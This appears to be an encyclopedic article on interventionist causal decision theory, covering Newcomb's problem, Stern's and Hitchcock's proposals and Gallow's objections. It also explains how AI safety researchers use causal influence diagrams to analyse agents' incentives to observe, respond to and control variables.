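# Interventionist decision theory and causal influence diagrams

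## Treating a choice as an intervention: Meek and Glymour's proposal

Interventionist decision theory is a form of causal decision theory, one of the two main rival accounts of rational choice in philosophy. It represents a choice as an intervention in a causal graph, meaning a change made to a system from outside, as when an experimenter gives a patient a drug. An act is then good or bad only because of what it causes, regardless of what it is a sign of. The theory dates from 1994, when the philosopher Clark Glymour and his student Christopher Meek applied to decision theory the graphical methods that Glymour, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines had developed for reasoning about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Reuben Stern have since developed it further. Researchers in AI safety use the same graphs, with extra nodes for decisions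 and utilities, to work out what an artificial agent has an incentive to learn or control.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph consists of variables and of arrows that run from each direct cause to its effect, never forming a cycle. With probabilities attached it is a causal Bayes net. A much-used example supposes, contrary to fact, that smoking does no harm, and that a gene makes its carriers both more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. The statistician R. A. Fisher once entertained a hypothesis of this kind. The graph has three variables and two arrows:

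Smoking ← Gene → Cancer

In an invented example, half the population carries the gene. Among carriers, 80% smoke and 30% get cancer. Among non-carriers, 20% smoke and 5% get cancer. Within each group, the cancer rate is the same for smokers and non-smokers. Four in five smokers then carry the gene, so the cancer rate among smokers is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. The rate is 10% among non-smokers and 17.5% in the whole population. Smoking is therefore evidence of a higher cancer risk, although it does not cause cancer in this example.

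The Causal Markov Condition is the axiom that connects the arrows to the probabilities. Under it, variables that are d-separated in the graph are probabilistically independent. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the path through it once its value is known. For example, if we already know that a person carries the gene, learning that the person smokes does not change the probability of cancer.

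Colliders work the other way round. A collider is a common effect of two variables on a path, and it blocks the path unless we know its value or the value of something it causes. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates this with Fiona, who eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another, each with its own supplier. Before she falls ill, learning whether the lunch was contaminated would give her no evidence about the dinner. But once she has food poisoning, hearing from the lunch restaurant that its food was fine gives her good reason to suspect the dinner.

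The axiom is plausible only for sets of variables that include the important common causes of their members. It also implies only independencies, so variables connected by an open path may or may not be correlated.

The graph also lets one distinguish what one learns by watching from what one learns by doing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance have less of a certain disease, but only because they care about their health and therefore exercise more. In a controlled trial, the subjects take the substance because the experimenters pay them to. The payment is unrelated to concern for health, so the correlation disappears. In Pearl's notation, the trial realises do(X=x), which means that it sets the variable X to the value x from outside. This removes X's dependence on its usual causes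 and leaves its effects intact.

The calculation is short. In the smoking example the probability of any combination of values is a product of three factors:

P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

Making someone smoke removes the middle factor, since the gene no longer affects whether that person smokes, and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of cancer under do(smoke) is therefore 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, and it is the same under do(abstain). When smoking was only observed, the probability was 25% for smokers and 10% for abstainers.

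### The evidential and the causal rule

Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance she would expect the best outcome, using ordinary conditional probability. Its usual formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and defines the conditional expected utility of an act x:

CEU(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × V(x, y)

Here y ranges over the states of the world, P(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and V(x, y) is the value of doing x in state y. According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act she expects to cause the best outcome and ignore what the act merely indicates. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, expected utility should then track an act's efficacy, not its auspiciousness. This requires a causal kind of probability in place of P(y | x). Interventionists supply one using do(x).

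Suppose that the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −100. Under the evidential rule, smoking has an expected utility of 1 − 25 = −24 and abstaining has one of −10, so the agent should abstain. If her options are treated as interventions instead of acts, the expected utilities are −16.5 for smoking and −17.5 for abstaining, so she should smoke.

Few evidential decision theorists are happy to abstain here, and many deny that their rule requires it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes the best-known defence, due to Ellery Eells. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle". An agent who notices the craving (or its absence) already has whatever evidence her smoking could provide about the gene, so the correlation between smoking and cancer vanishes. The defence works in some cases, but Stern, in *The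 Chances of Choices*, points to others it does not cover, such as one where a predictor forecasts both what a person feels inclined to do and whether she will follow through.

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, involves such a predictor. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. A natural causal graph of the problem has the same shape as the graph for the smoking example. The agent's disposition is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and the choice has no influence on the opaque box's contents.

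Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent performs, and let p be the agent's unconditional probability that the million is there.

| | Conditioning on the act | Conditioning on an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

In the left-hand column, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. In the right-hand column, the choice doesn't change p, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

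### The argument of 1994

Meek and Glymour argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of this debate is misplaced, contrary to the usual view that the two columns belong to irreconcilable norms. On their account, the disputes depend on whether one conditions on an event E or on an action I that brings E about. Stern has reconstructed Meek and Glymour's reasoning step by step.

It starts from the norm of choice. Everyone may maximise conditional expected utility by Jeffrey's formula, causal decision theorists included. What the formula leaves open is how to describe the options, and Stern describes them as decisions:

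CEU(decide(x)) = Σ_y P(y | decide(x)) × V(decide(x), y)

Then comes a claim about what a decision is. To decide on x is to intervene on X. In the graph the decision appears as an extra variable I, which has an arrow into X, has no causes among the other variables, and can fix X at any of its values. For the smoker:

I → Smoking ← Gene → Cancer

The Causal Markov Condition implies that the agent's intervention, I, is independent of the gene and of cancer. The only path from I to Cancer runs through Smoking, where two arrows collide. An agent who is still deliberating does not know whether she will smoke, so the collider blocks the path. In general, an intervention on X is independent of whatever X does not cause, provided that the agent has no evidence about anything downstream of X. (Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* later extended the approach to agents who do have such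 evidence.) The same reasoning makes the intervention independent of the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so Jeffrey's formula favours taking two boxes without any causal addition.

Someone who denies that a choice is an intervention, and treats it as one more effect of the agent's disposition, can apply the same formula and take one box. Meek and Glymour therefore wrote, in a passage that Stern quotes, that where the camps recommend different acts, "they differ about whether an action is an intervention". Meek and Glymour did not say whether agents should always think of their actions as interventions.

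In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern explains why a causal decision theorist might welcome the proposal. Two-boxers ordinarily have to make an awkward concession about rational choice, that an agent should expect to be better off taking only one box, and then explain why she should take both anyway. If the options are interventions, she should expect to be better off intervening to take both boxes, so two-boxers no longer have to make that concession.

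However, the diagnosis oversimplifies the historical dispute. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms built causal theories that consider separately the hypotheses that the box is full and that it is empty. Taking both boxes yields more money under each. Schwarz observes that this reasoning supports taking both boxes without treating the act as an intervention. A follower of Lewis could agree with a one-boxer about every arrow in the causal graph and still disagree about what to do.

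### Whether conditioning on an intervention is ordinary conditioning

Meek and Glymour's claim to have left Jeffrey's norm unchanged depends on the values of their intervention variable. The variable has one value for each act and another for "no intervention", under which X follows its usual causes. In the example, the values are "intervene to smoke", "intervene to abstain" and "no intervention". The 25% cancer rate among smokers is conditional on "no intervention".

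If the first two values have positive probability, the probability of cancer given an intervention to smoke and its probability given smoking are both ordinary conditional probabilities from one distribution. Suppose 10% of people intervene to smoke and 10% intervene to abstain, regardless of their genes. The probability of cancer is then 17.5% given an intervention to smoke and 23.5% given smoking from any cause. The second figure is slightly lower than before because some smokers have now intervened to smoke.

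But Stern notes that Meek and Glymour think of the variable as actually set to "no intervention", with the other values merely hypothetical. Those values then have probability zero. An ordinary conditional probability P(A | B) is the ratio of P(A and B) to P(B), so it is undefined when P(B) is zero. Stern concludes that the proposal in this form breaks with evidential decision theory after all. The agent considers what would be likely given a hypothetical act, as causal decision theorists already did, rather than what is likely given what she actually does. P(y | do(x)) is likewise not a true conditional probability, despite the vertical bar. An interventionist who wants to keep Jeffrey's rule therefore has to give interventions a positive probability.

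Franz Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, takes the opposite view. Learning that X=x is true is one thing, Huber argues, and learning that it has been made true is to learn something more. An observer who hears only that a person smokes should raise the probability of the gene from 50% to 80%. If the observer hears that someone made the person smoke, the background circumstances are still whatever they were, and the gene stays at 50%. To compute the result, Huber conditions on the act within each possible setting of its direct causes (its "parents", pa) and then averages, giving each setting the probability it had beforehand:

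P(y | do(x)) = Σ_pa P(y | x, pa) × P(pa)

With the gene as the only parent of smoking, this again gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. Every term on the right is an ordinary probability. Huber infers that Meek and Glymour's version of causal decision theory is the kind of evidential decision theory that uses the agent's total evidence.

The equation is not in doubt, and it differs from ordinary conditioning only in its weights. An agent who merely conditioned on smoking would use P(pa | x), here 80% and 20%, and get back to 25%. The information that she brings the act about all by herself entitles her to the older weights, but Huber says only that her evidence "often" includes this. A one-boxer will answer that in Newcomb's problem it does not. So even if Huber is right about the mathematics of conditioning, the disagreement is still, as Meek and Glymour held, about whether a choice is an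 intervention.

### Whether choices are interventions

That claim sounds plausible partly because "intervene" has a looser everyday sense, in which anyone who chooses freely intervenes in the course of events. In the technical sense, an intervention requires a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the graph. Schwarz raises two objections on this point.

The first concerns whether interventions are available. A predictor may sometimes be wrong because something besides the agent's disposition affects the choice, or because the predictor reads the disposition imperfectly. If only the second is true, the disposition fully determines the choice. The choice then has no independent cause, so do(one box) has nothing to refer to, but the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz compares the agent to a robot. Almost nobody thinks robots have libertarian free will, which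 requires choices that prior causes don't determine. Yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them.

The other objection is that an intervention need not be something the agent does. Suppose that random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles sometimes cause her to take one box. The fluctuations meet the technical definition of an intervention because they are independent of her disposition and determine what her hand does. But she has no control over them, and her beliefs and desires don't affect them. If we judged the merits of one-boxing by conditioning on such a twitch, we would be judging something that happens to her.

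An interventionist can deal with the twitch by requiring that the intervention be the agent's own decision. Meek and Glymour's phrase about an action to bring about E already suggests this requirement. But it makes the problem of availability worse. A decision is the agent's own largely because it comes from her beliefs, desires and character, which a good predictor studies. Schwarz argues in a later post, *IDT again*, that a decision in Newcomb's problem can hardly count as an outside factor, since the agent should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she actually decides.

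Stern states a reply on behalf of the interventionist two-boxer, who accepts that the agent should be confident that she is not intervening. On this view, a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous, meaning that no other factor under consideration causes it, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore be confident that she is not making a genuine choice. But she should set aside the possibilities in which she is not, and choose on the assumption that she is, in which case taking two boxes is better. Interventionists are not alone in doubting that Newcomb's problem offers a real choice. Stern cites Jeffrey's late work for a similar thought.

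The proposal considerably limits who can receive advice. Schwarz's fully determined robot gets none, because by this standard it never chooses. In Newcomb's problem, the advice covers only an unlikely case. To estimate roughly how unlikely, suppose that some subjects intervene and that the predictor, who cannot foresee an intervention, predicts half of their choices correctly by luck. A 99% record then allows at most two interveners in every hundred subjects. The recommendation to take two boxes applies only to them, and a subject has no particular reason to think that she is one of them. If the predictor could not possibly be wrong, no subject would be an intervener.

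Setting the other cases aside can change the verdict. An agent who considered them might average the two columns of the table, weighted by her confidence that she is intervening. She would then take two boxes only if that confidence exceeded 979/980, or about 99.9%. The verdict thus depends almost entirely on the thesis that unfree choices do not count, and that thesis is open to doubt. The agent does not know which act she will perform, and she will perform whichever one she settles on. That seems enough to make what to do a real question for her, whatever causes her to settle on that act.

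In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern allows that the interventionist conception of choice may be too demanding. If it is, Stern says, the framework would provide the beginnings of a new argument against causal decision theory's recommendations.

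## Where conditioning on an intervention misleads: uncertain chances and known outcomes

Even if every choice is an intervention, an agent who follows Jeffrey's formula can still act on a correlation that her act does not produce. This can happen when she is unsure of the chances (the objective probabilities that go with her causal graph) or when she has exotic evidence, meaning evidence about something causally downstream of her choice. Stern has proposed repairs for both problems, but most of them give up part of what made Meek and Glymour's proposal attractive.

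### Uncertain chances

The Causal Markov Condition is plausible as a claim about chances, but Meek and Glymour's argument also requires it to hold for the agent's credences (her degrees of belief), and reasonable credences can violate it. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern imagines two meteorologists who both treat rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai as independent. The first gives each event an 80% chance, and the second gives each a 40% chance. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which, so your credence in bad air is 60%. Then you see rain in New Orleans. Rain was twice as likely on the first meteorologist's figures, so your credence that the first is right should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and your credence in bad air to about 67%, even though you still don't believe that the weather in one city has any causal connection with the air in the other.

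A choice can provide the same kind of evidence. The objection comes from Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, and Schwarz works it through with numbers. The agent is certain of this graph:

Intervention → Act ← Common cause → Outcome

But she splits her credence evenly between two hypotheses about the chances. Under H1, the intervention to perform the act and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9. Under H2, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent under either hypothesis, as the Causal Markov Condition requires. However, the intervention (I) is evidence for H1, and H1 makes the outcome (O) likely:

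Cr(H1 | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Cr(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she intervenes to do the opposite, the weights swap and her credence in the outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Suppose she values the outcome at 100 and the act itself at −1. Jeffrey's formula gives the act a total value of 81 and the alternative a value of 18, so she chooses the act even though it has no influence on the outcome.

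One possible defence is that she should not average the hypotheses. Jiji Zhang, Teddy Seidenfeld and Hailin Liu have suggested that an agent in this position should keep a set of probability functions, each of which satisfies the Causal Markov Condition. Stern replies that averaging is at least permissible. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair and that it has two heads can reasonably have a credence of 0.75 in heads.

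Stern's remedy of 2017 was to change the formula:

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) × Σ_o Cr(o | do(a), K) × V(o)

Each K is a causal model, made up of a graph and its chances. The agent calculates the expected value of an intervention within each model, then averages the results, weighted by her credences in the models before she supposed that she would act. In Schwarz's example, the probability of the outcome is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever she does. The act has an expected value of 49 and the alternative 50, so she keeps her money.

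The formula adapts one by David Lewis that averages over "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies in full how everything the agent cares about depends on her acts. The philosopher James Joyce objected that people cannot entertain hypotheses so detailed. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, the dissertation from which the 2017 paper grew, Stern (2016) replaced these hypotheses with causal models because an ordinary decision-maker can have opinions about a graph with a few variables. The formula also covers an agent who is unsure which arrows belong in the graph, such as someone unsure whether smoking causes cancer. But it is no longer Jeffrey's formula, so an interventionist who adopts it can't say, with Meek and Glymour, that everyone follows the same norm and disagrees only about what an act is.

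### Whether the remedy still needs interventions

Schwarz calls Stern's formula "doubly causal" because it averages over causal hypotheses and also replaces acts with interventions. He at first argued that the averaging is enough. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider two causal models with the same arrows, one in which the opaque box is certainly empty and one in which it certainly contains the million. This is a natural way to describe the chances at the time of the decision, since the predictor has already acted. The agent can then argue for taking both boxes without appealing to interventions. The result is more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the hypotheses. It applies even to an agent whose disposition fully determines her choice, and it doesn't require evaluating acts by conditioning on a muscle twitch.

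Schwarz had second thoughts after a conversation with Stern. Causal modellers usually assume a Minimality Condition, which rules out any graph that would still satisfy the Causal Markov Condition with an arrow removed. If the opaque box is certain to be empty, the probability that it is empty presumably doesn't vary with the prediction. The arrow from the prediction to the box could then be removed, so the model violates Minimality. In *IDT again*, Schwarz considers keeping the arrow by using unusual conditional probabilities that encode the causal facts, but these don't fit what causal modellers ordinarily assume.

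With orthodox models, an agent who knows the predictor's success rate has only one hypothesis to consider, so averaging over hypotheses changes nothing. The verdict again depends on whether her choice is an intervention. Schwarz doubts that it is, and concludes that even Stern's formula recommends acting on a spurious correlation in Newcomb's problem.

This retreat is not a problem for Lewis and Skyrms, who never required their hypotheses to satisfy Minimality. Their followers can keep the two hypotheses about the box and do without interventions, though they can't derive those hypotheses from an orthodox causal model. But an interventionist who insists on orthodox models still has to defend the claim that choices are interventions.

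An agent may also be unsure whether she is intervening, but Meek and Glymour's advice covers only agents who are sure one way or the other. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that it can be reasonable to be unsure, and that their advice also overlooks differences between the ways of failing to intervene. According to Stern, the most natural extension of their framework to unsure agents fails, and a generalised form of the 2017 theory does better.

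### Known outcomes

Hitchcock's 2016 extension of the approach deals with "exotic" situations, such as those involving crystal balls or time travellers, in which the agent already knows something about the effects of her choice. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern illustrates Hitchcock's treatment with a person who would enjoy smoking and would hate to get lung cancer. This time smoking does cause cancer, but only by blackening the lungs:

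Intervention → Smoking → Black lungs → Cancer

An oracle tells a woman deciding whether to smoke that a future medical test will find her lungs blackened. On Hitchcock's treatment, she should first suppose that she intervenes and then condition on what she has learned. Knowing the state of her lungs blocks the path from her intervention to cancer, so smoking is no longer evidence of cancer and she may as well smoke for enjoyment.

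The order of the two steps matters. Suppose that lungs blacken in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and that cancer follows in 50% of people with black lungs and 2% of everyone else. On Hitchcock's treatment, she supposes the intervention first and then conditions on the oracle's news, so the probability of cancer is 50% whether she smokes or not. If she conditioned first, supposing an intervention afterward would make it uncertain again whether her lungs blacken, and the probability of cancer would be 45.2% if she smoked and 6.8% if she abstained.

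Stern thinks she should clearly smoke, since she knows her lungs will blacken. Traditional causal decision theorists have trouble justifying this verdict in a principled way, because what smoking causes does not depend on what the agent knows. Hitchcock's approach justifies it easily, because it evaluates smoking by what the intervention is evidence for, given everything she knows.

That reliance on evidence causes trouble when the known outcome is a collider. Stern's clearest example, Fallen Door, comes from the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga. Tonight a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal what he can. An infallible crystal ball shows you that your front door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little.

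Intervention → Kick → Door down ← Burglary

Kicking and burglary were independent until you learned about their common effect, the broken door. If you kick, your kick explains the broken door and the probability of burglary is still 1 in 1,000. If you refrain and nothing else could have broken the door, the burglar must have chosen your house. If a burglary costs you $10,000 and the pain of the kick is equivalent to losing $10, Jeffrey's formula values kicking at −$20 and refraining at −$10,000, even when the options are interventions. But the burglar chooses a house by rolling a die, which your kick does not influence.

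Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention, just as the theory already treats the agent's options. You condition on an intervention that breaks the door, rather than on the door being broken. An extra variable with an arrow into "Door down" represents this intervention, which removes the door's dependence on both the kick and the burglar.

| What you condition on | Probability of burglary if you kick | Probability of burglary if you refrain | Better act |
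|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the door | 0.1% | 0.1% | Refrain |
| The broken door | 0.1% | 100% | Kick |
| An intervention that breaks the door | 0.1% | 0.1% | Refrain |

The method works for any collider downstream of the choice. An intervention on the collider is not an effect of the choice, so conditioning on the intervention can't open a path between the choice and anything else. The method also handles a version of the smoking case in which a gene blackens the lungs and protects against cancer. On Hitchcock's treatment, abstaining in that case would be good news about the gene, which would give the agent a reason to abstain.

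This procedure is hard to justify. Bayesians normally require people to condition on exactly what they have learned, and you have learned from the crystal ball that the door will be down, not that it will come down for reasons unconnected with you or the burglar. Stern accepts that your beliefs should take seriously the possibility that the burglar breaks the door, but under the proposal you should ignore this possibility when deciding what to do.

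The justification comes from a conception of choice that Stern finds in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that, for the person deciding, "what we do affects only the probability of the future". On Stern's reading, a deliberating agent must treat her choice as irrelevant to whatever she regards as settled. Usually only past events are settled for her, and representing her choice as an intervention is enough to make it irrelevant to them. When she has foreseen part of the future, that part is settled too, and she must also treat the evidence as the product of an intervention. Stern notes that anyone unwilling to depart from ordinary Bayesian updating might take this as the start of an argument against causal decision theory.

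The procedure is also useful outside fictional cases. Suppose your lungs are already black, and you have a statistical model from a medical journal. Its only variable for the lungs is their future state, which is downstream of smoking. You know your lungs will stay black, but if you condition on their future blackness, the model treats your present choice as a possible explanation of it. Here Stern's update is correct even as a matter of belief, because your lungs are black for reasons independent of what you are about to do.

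### Gallow's objection

In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), J. Dmitri Gallow argues that causal decision theorists need no special treatment of exotic evidence. One of the cases is directed against Hitchcock. Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You must put a decorative sticker on one of them, and an oracle says that the gift you choose will be the one with the toy. Hitchcock's treatment implies that you should put the sticker on your own gift, since you are then certain to have the toy. But the sticker doesn't move the toy. Someone who could see inside the gifts would think you foolish to pay $90 to put the sticker on yours, whichever gift held the toy.

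Gallow concludes from this case, against Meek and Glymour, that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what makes an act worth choosing, and that agreement about the nature of action would not settle the dispute. Even if everyone agrees that placing the sticker is an intervention, evidential decision theorists will still recommend putting it on your own gift, and causal decision theorists will still say that it makes no difference. Fallen Door supports the same conclusion. Meek and Glymour's diagnosis therefore fails at least for agents with exotic evidence, unless interventionists can deny that these agents have a choice.

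Gallow argues against Stern by returning to the smoker and adding that hardly anything except smoking blackens the lungs. If the smoker smokes and dies of cancer, her choice to smoke has killed her. She knew that her lungs would blacken, but not that they would blacken whatever she did. If she had abstained, she should have concluded that the oracle was probably wrong.

In Gallow's other, simpler case, you can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle says that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. On Stern's approach, as Gallow interprets it, you suppose that something independent of your choice makes you $100 richer, and then ask what would happen if you took the $1. You would still end up $100 richer, so taking the $1 seems permissible.

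Stern answers in a footnote to *The Chances of Choices*. In Gallow's examples, the agent is certain that the foreseen event will result from the choice she is making. She should then be certain that she is not making a genuine choice, and the norms of rational choice do not apply to her. On this view, Stern's theory does not apply to her either, so it does not permit her to take the $1.

The reply is consistent, but it avoids a bad recommendation by making none to someone who could pick up $100. It also depends on her being certain. If she assigns even a tiny probability to becoming $100 richer from an independent source, she can no longer rule out that her choice is genuine. Under Stern's theory, she should then deliberate as if it were genuine, and she is again permitted to take the $1.

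### Constraints on the chances of choices

Stern's *The Chances of Choices* (preprint February 2024, forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*) returns to Meek and Glymour's original plan of applying Jeffrey's formula to interventions. Stern tries to make the plan work by restricting which choices count as genuine.

The restriction relies on a short proof. An agent who is unsure which of several chance hypotheses P_1, …, P_n is true has an overall probability function Q, which averages them with her credences α_i as weights. Suppose that X and Y are independent under every hypothesis and that every hypothesis gives X the same probability c. Then:

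Q(X | Y) = Σ_i α_i P_i(X) P_i(Y) / Σ_i α_i P_i(Y) = c = Q(X)

The independence therefore still holds after averaging. If all the hypotheses assign the same chance to her choosing X, her choosing it is no evidence for any of them. In Schwarz's example, the problem arose because one hypothesis gave the intervention a chance of 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1. If both had given it a chance of 0.5, her credence in the outcome would have stayed at 0.5.

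Either of two possible constraints on choice would guarantee this agreement. Under Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance of each option. Under Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance. An agent who takes her choice to meet the second constraint is also certain of the chances, so either constraint solves the problem of uncertain chances.

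Only Chance Indifference helps with exotic evidence. In Fallen Door, suppose the chance of kicking is 50% before you look into the crystal ball. Given that the door will be down, the chance of kicking rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 99.9%. This rise is compatible with Chance Transparency, because you can be certain of the new figure, but it violates Chance Indifference. If the door will be down because of what you are now deciding, your choice is not genuine, so you should consider only the possibilities in which the door comes down for independent reasons. Stern had earlier defended this procedure by appeal to Ramsey. Chance Indifference thus explains why a genuine choice must be irrelevant to what the agent already knows, as well as free of outside causes.

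Both constraints are hard to believe. Stern supports Chance Transparency by citing Elizabeth Anscombe and other philosophers of action who hold that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. But being certain of an exact chance requires much more than knowing what one is doing. A person torn between two jobs may have no idea whether her chance of taking the first is 40% or 60%.

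Chance Indifference expresses the common thought that a choice is fully one's own only if nothing has tilted the odds beforehand. But as Stern acknowledges, upbringing, genes and personality constantly tilt them. A sensible person offered $1 or $100 is almost certain to take the $100, so by this standard she has no genuine choice. The chances the constraint requires also depend on how one counts the options. If taking both boxes with the left hand and with the right hand are separate options, the chance of taking one box must be a third instead of a half.

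Stern does not insist that either constraint is true, and the 2017 formula does not depend on them. Stern still thinks that anyone willing to give up Jeffrey's rule can use the formula to reach causal decision theory's verdicts when the agent has no exotic evidence.

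## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives they reveal

AI safety researchers use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with decision and utility nodes. A designer can sometimes use a diagram of a planned system to show in advance that the system would gain nothing by manipulating its users.

### From decision analysis to AI safety

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) traces them to work that Ronald Howard, James Matheson and others published in the 1970s and 1980s. These diagrams were only partly causal. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter made clear in the 1990s that an ordinary influence diagram implies that a decision affects the variables downstream of it, but the other arrows may represent only correlations. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described "functional" influence diagrams, which add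 decisions to structural causal models of the kind Pearl had developed.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, required every arrow in an influence diagram to be causal. They used these diagrams to study what an AI system would gain from observing a variable and what it would gain from controlling one. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, added two concepts that account for what the system can actually do. *Agent Incentives* (2021) covers all four concepts and gives a graphical test for each.

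This line of work developed independently of the philosophers'. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 one cites Meek and Glymour, Hitchcock or Stern. The 2019 paper does cite Meek, but for a 1995 theorem about d-separation. Both literatures grew out of the graphical models of Pearl and his contemporaries.

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to advise clients, whereas Carey and colleagues use them to predict how a system will behave, assuming it is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. We can predict without reading a chess program's code, for example, that it will try to capture the opponent's queen. Analysts used the value of a piece of information to work out how much a client should pay for it, but a designer can now use that value to identify information a system may use. An employer might want a program that screens job applicants not to use their ethnicity, no matter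 how well ethnicity predicts whatever the program is rewarded for.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else. All the arrows are causal, and an arrow into a decision also shows that the agent observes the variable at its tail before deciding.

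Each chance or utility node has a probability distribution that depends on its parents. A decision node has no distribution until someone supplies a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to its decision. The policy turns the diagram into an ordinary causal Bayes net, from which one can calculate the expected sum of the utilities. An optimal policy maximizes that expected sum.

The structural version of the diagram replaces the probabilities with functions. Every variable except the decision is a deterministic function of its parents and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. Because all the randomness is in the noise, one can hold the noise fixed and ask what would have happened to the same person if the agent had decided differently. A plain causal influence diagram allows interventions, do(X=x), but isn't enough to answer counterfactual questions like this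 one.

### Knowing and responding

The value of information, which Howard introduced in 1966, is how much observing a variable raises the highest expected utility an agent can achieve. Carey gives the example of a player who wins 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed. Seeing the coin first raises the expected winnings from 0.5 to 1, so the information is worth 0.5.

The graphical test uses d-separation: a variable can have value of information only if it is not downstream of the decision and is d-connected (that is, not d-separated) to some utility that the decision affects, given the decision and whatever else the agent observes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count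 alone, so the estimate adds nothing once the system has the count. The user's true level of physical activity would be worth knowing, but the system cannot observe it.

An optimal policy can therefore ignore the walking estimate, and the arrow from the estimate to the decision is a useless information link. Analysts delete all such links before they test for certain other incentives. Otherwise, anything that influenced the walking estimate would seem able to influence the system's behaviour.

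Value of information doesn't depend on whether the agent can get the information. Carey and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. They propose the response incentive as an alternative. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy's decision would change under some intervention on that variable. The test is to delete the useless information links and check whether a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision.

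The standard example is an imaginary university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these.

Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy ← Predicted grade

Two more arrows run from high school and gender into the predicted grade, which is the decision. Accuracy is the utility. The link from gender is useless, so it is removed. The table shows which incentives the graph permits, including two kinds that concern control.

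| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |

The first two columns differ for both race and education. If the predictor already has an applicant's school as an input, adding race would not make it more accurate, but its predictions still respond to race because race influences the school. Adding the quality of an applicant's education would improve accuracy, but the predictions don't respond to it because no path leads from education to the prediction.

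This matters for counterfactual fairness, a standard proposed by Matt Kusner and colleagues. A prediction is counterfactually unfair if changing a person's race or gender would have changed it. Any predictor that uses gender could be unfair in this sense. Carey proves that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. In those cases, the most accurate predictions must be unfair. In the example, this can happen with race but not with gender.

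The designer can remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. But gender is then the only input left, and it doesn't help predict grades, so an optimal predictor might as well predict the same grade for every applicant. Some critics also think counterfactual fairness is too strict. They see nothing wrong with a prediction if race affects it only through a factor that is reasonable to use.

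In other settings, a designer wants a response incentive. For example, a system that people can safely switch off has to respond to the instruction to shut down.

### Controlling

The value of control is how much the highest expected utility would rise if the agent could set a variable itself. The player who guesses the coin would also gain 0.5 from control, by always setting the coin to heads. The test is again to delete useless information links, then look for a directed path from the variable to a utility. Grades pass the test in the university example, since a predictor that could set everyone's grade could easily predict it.

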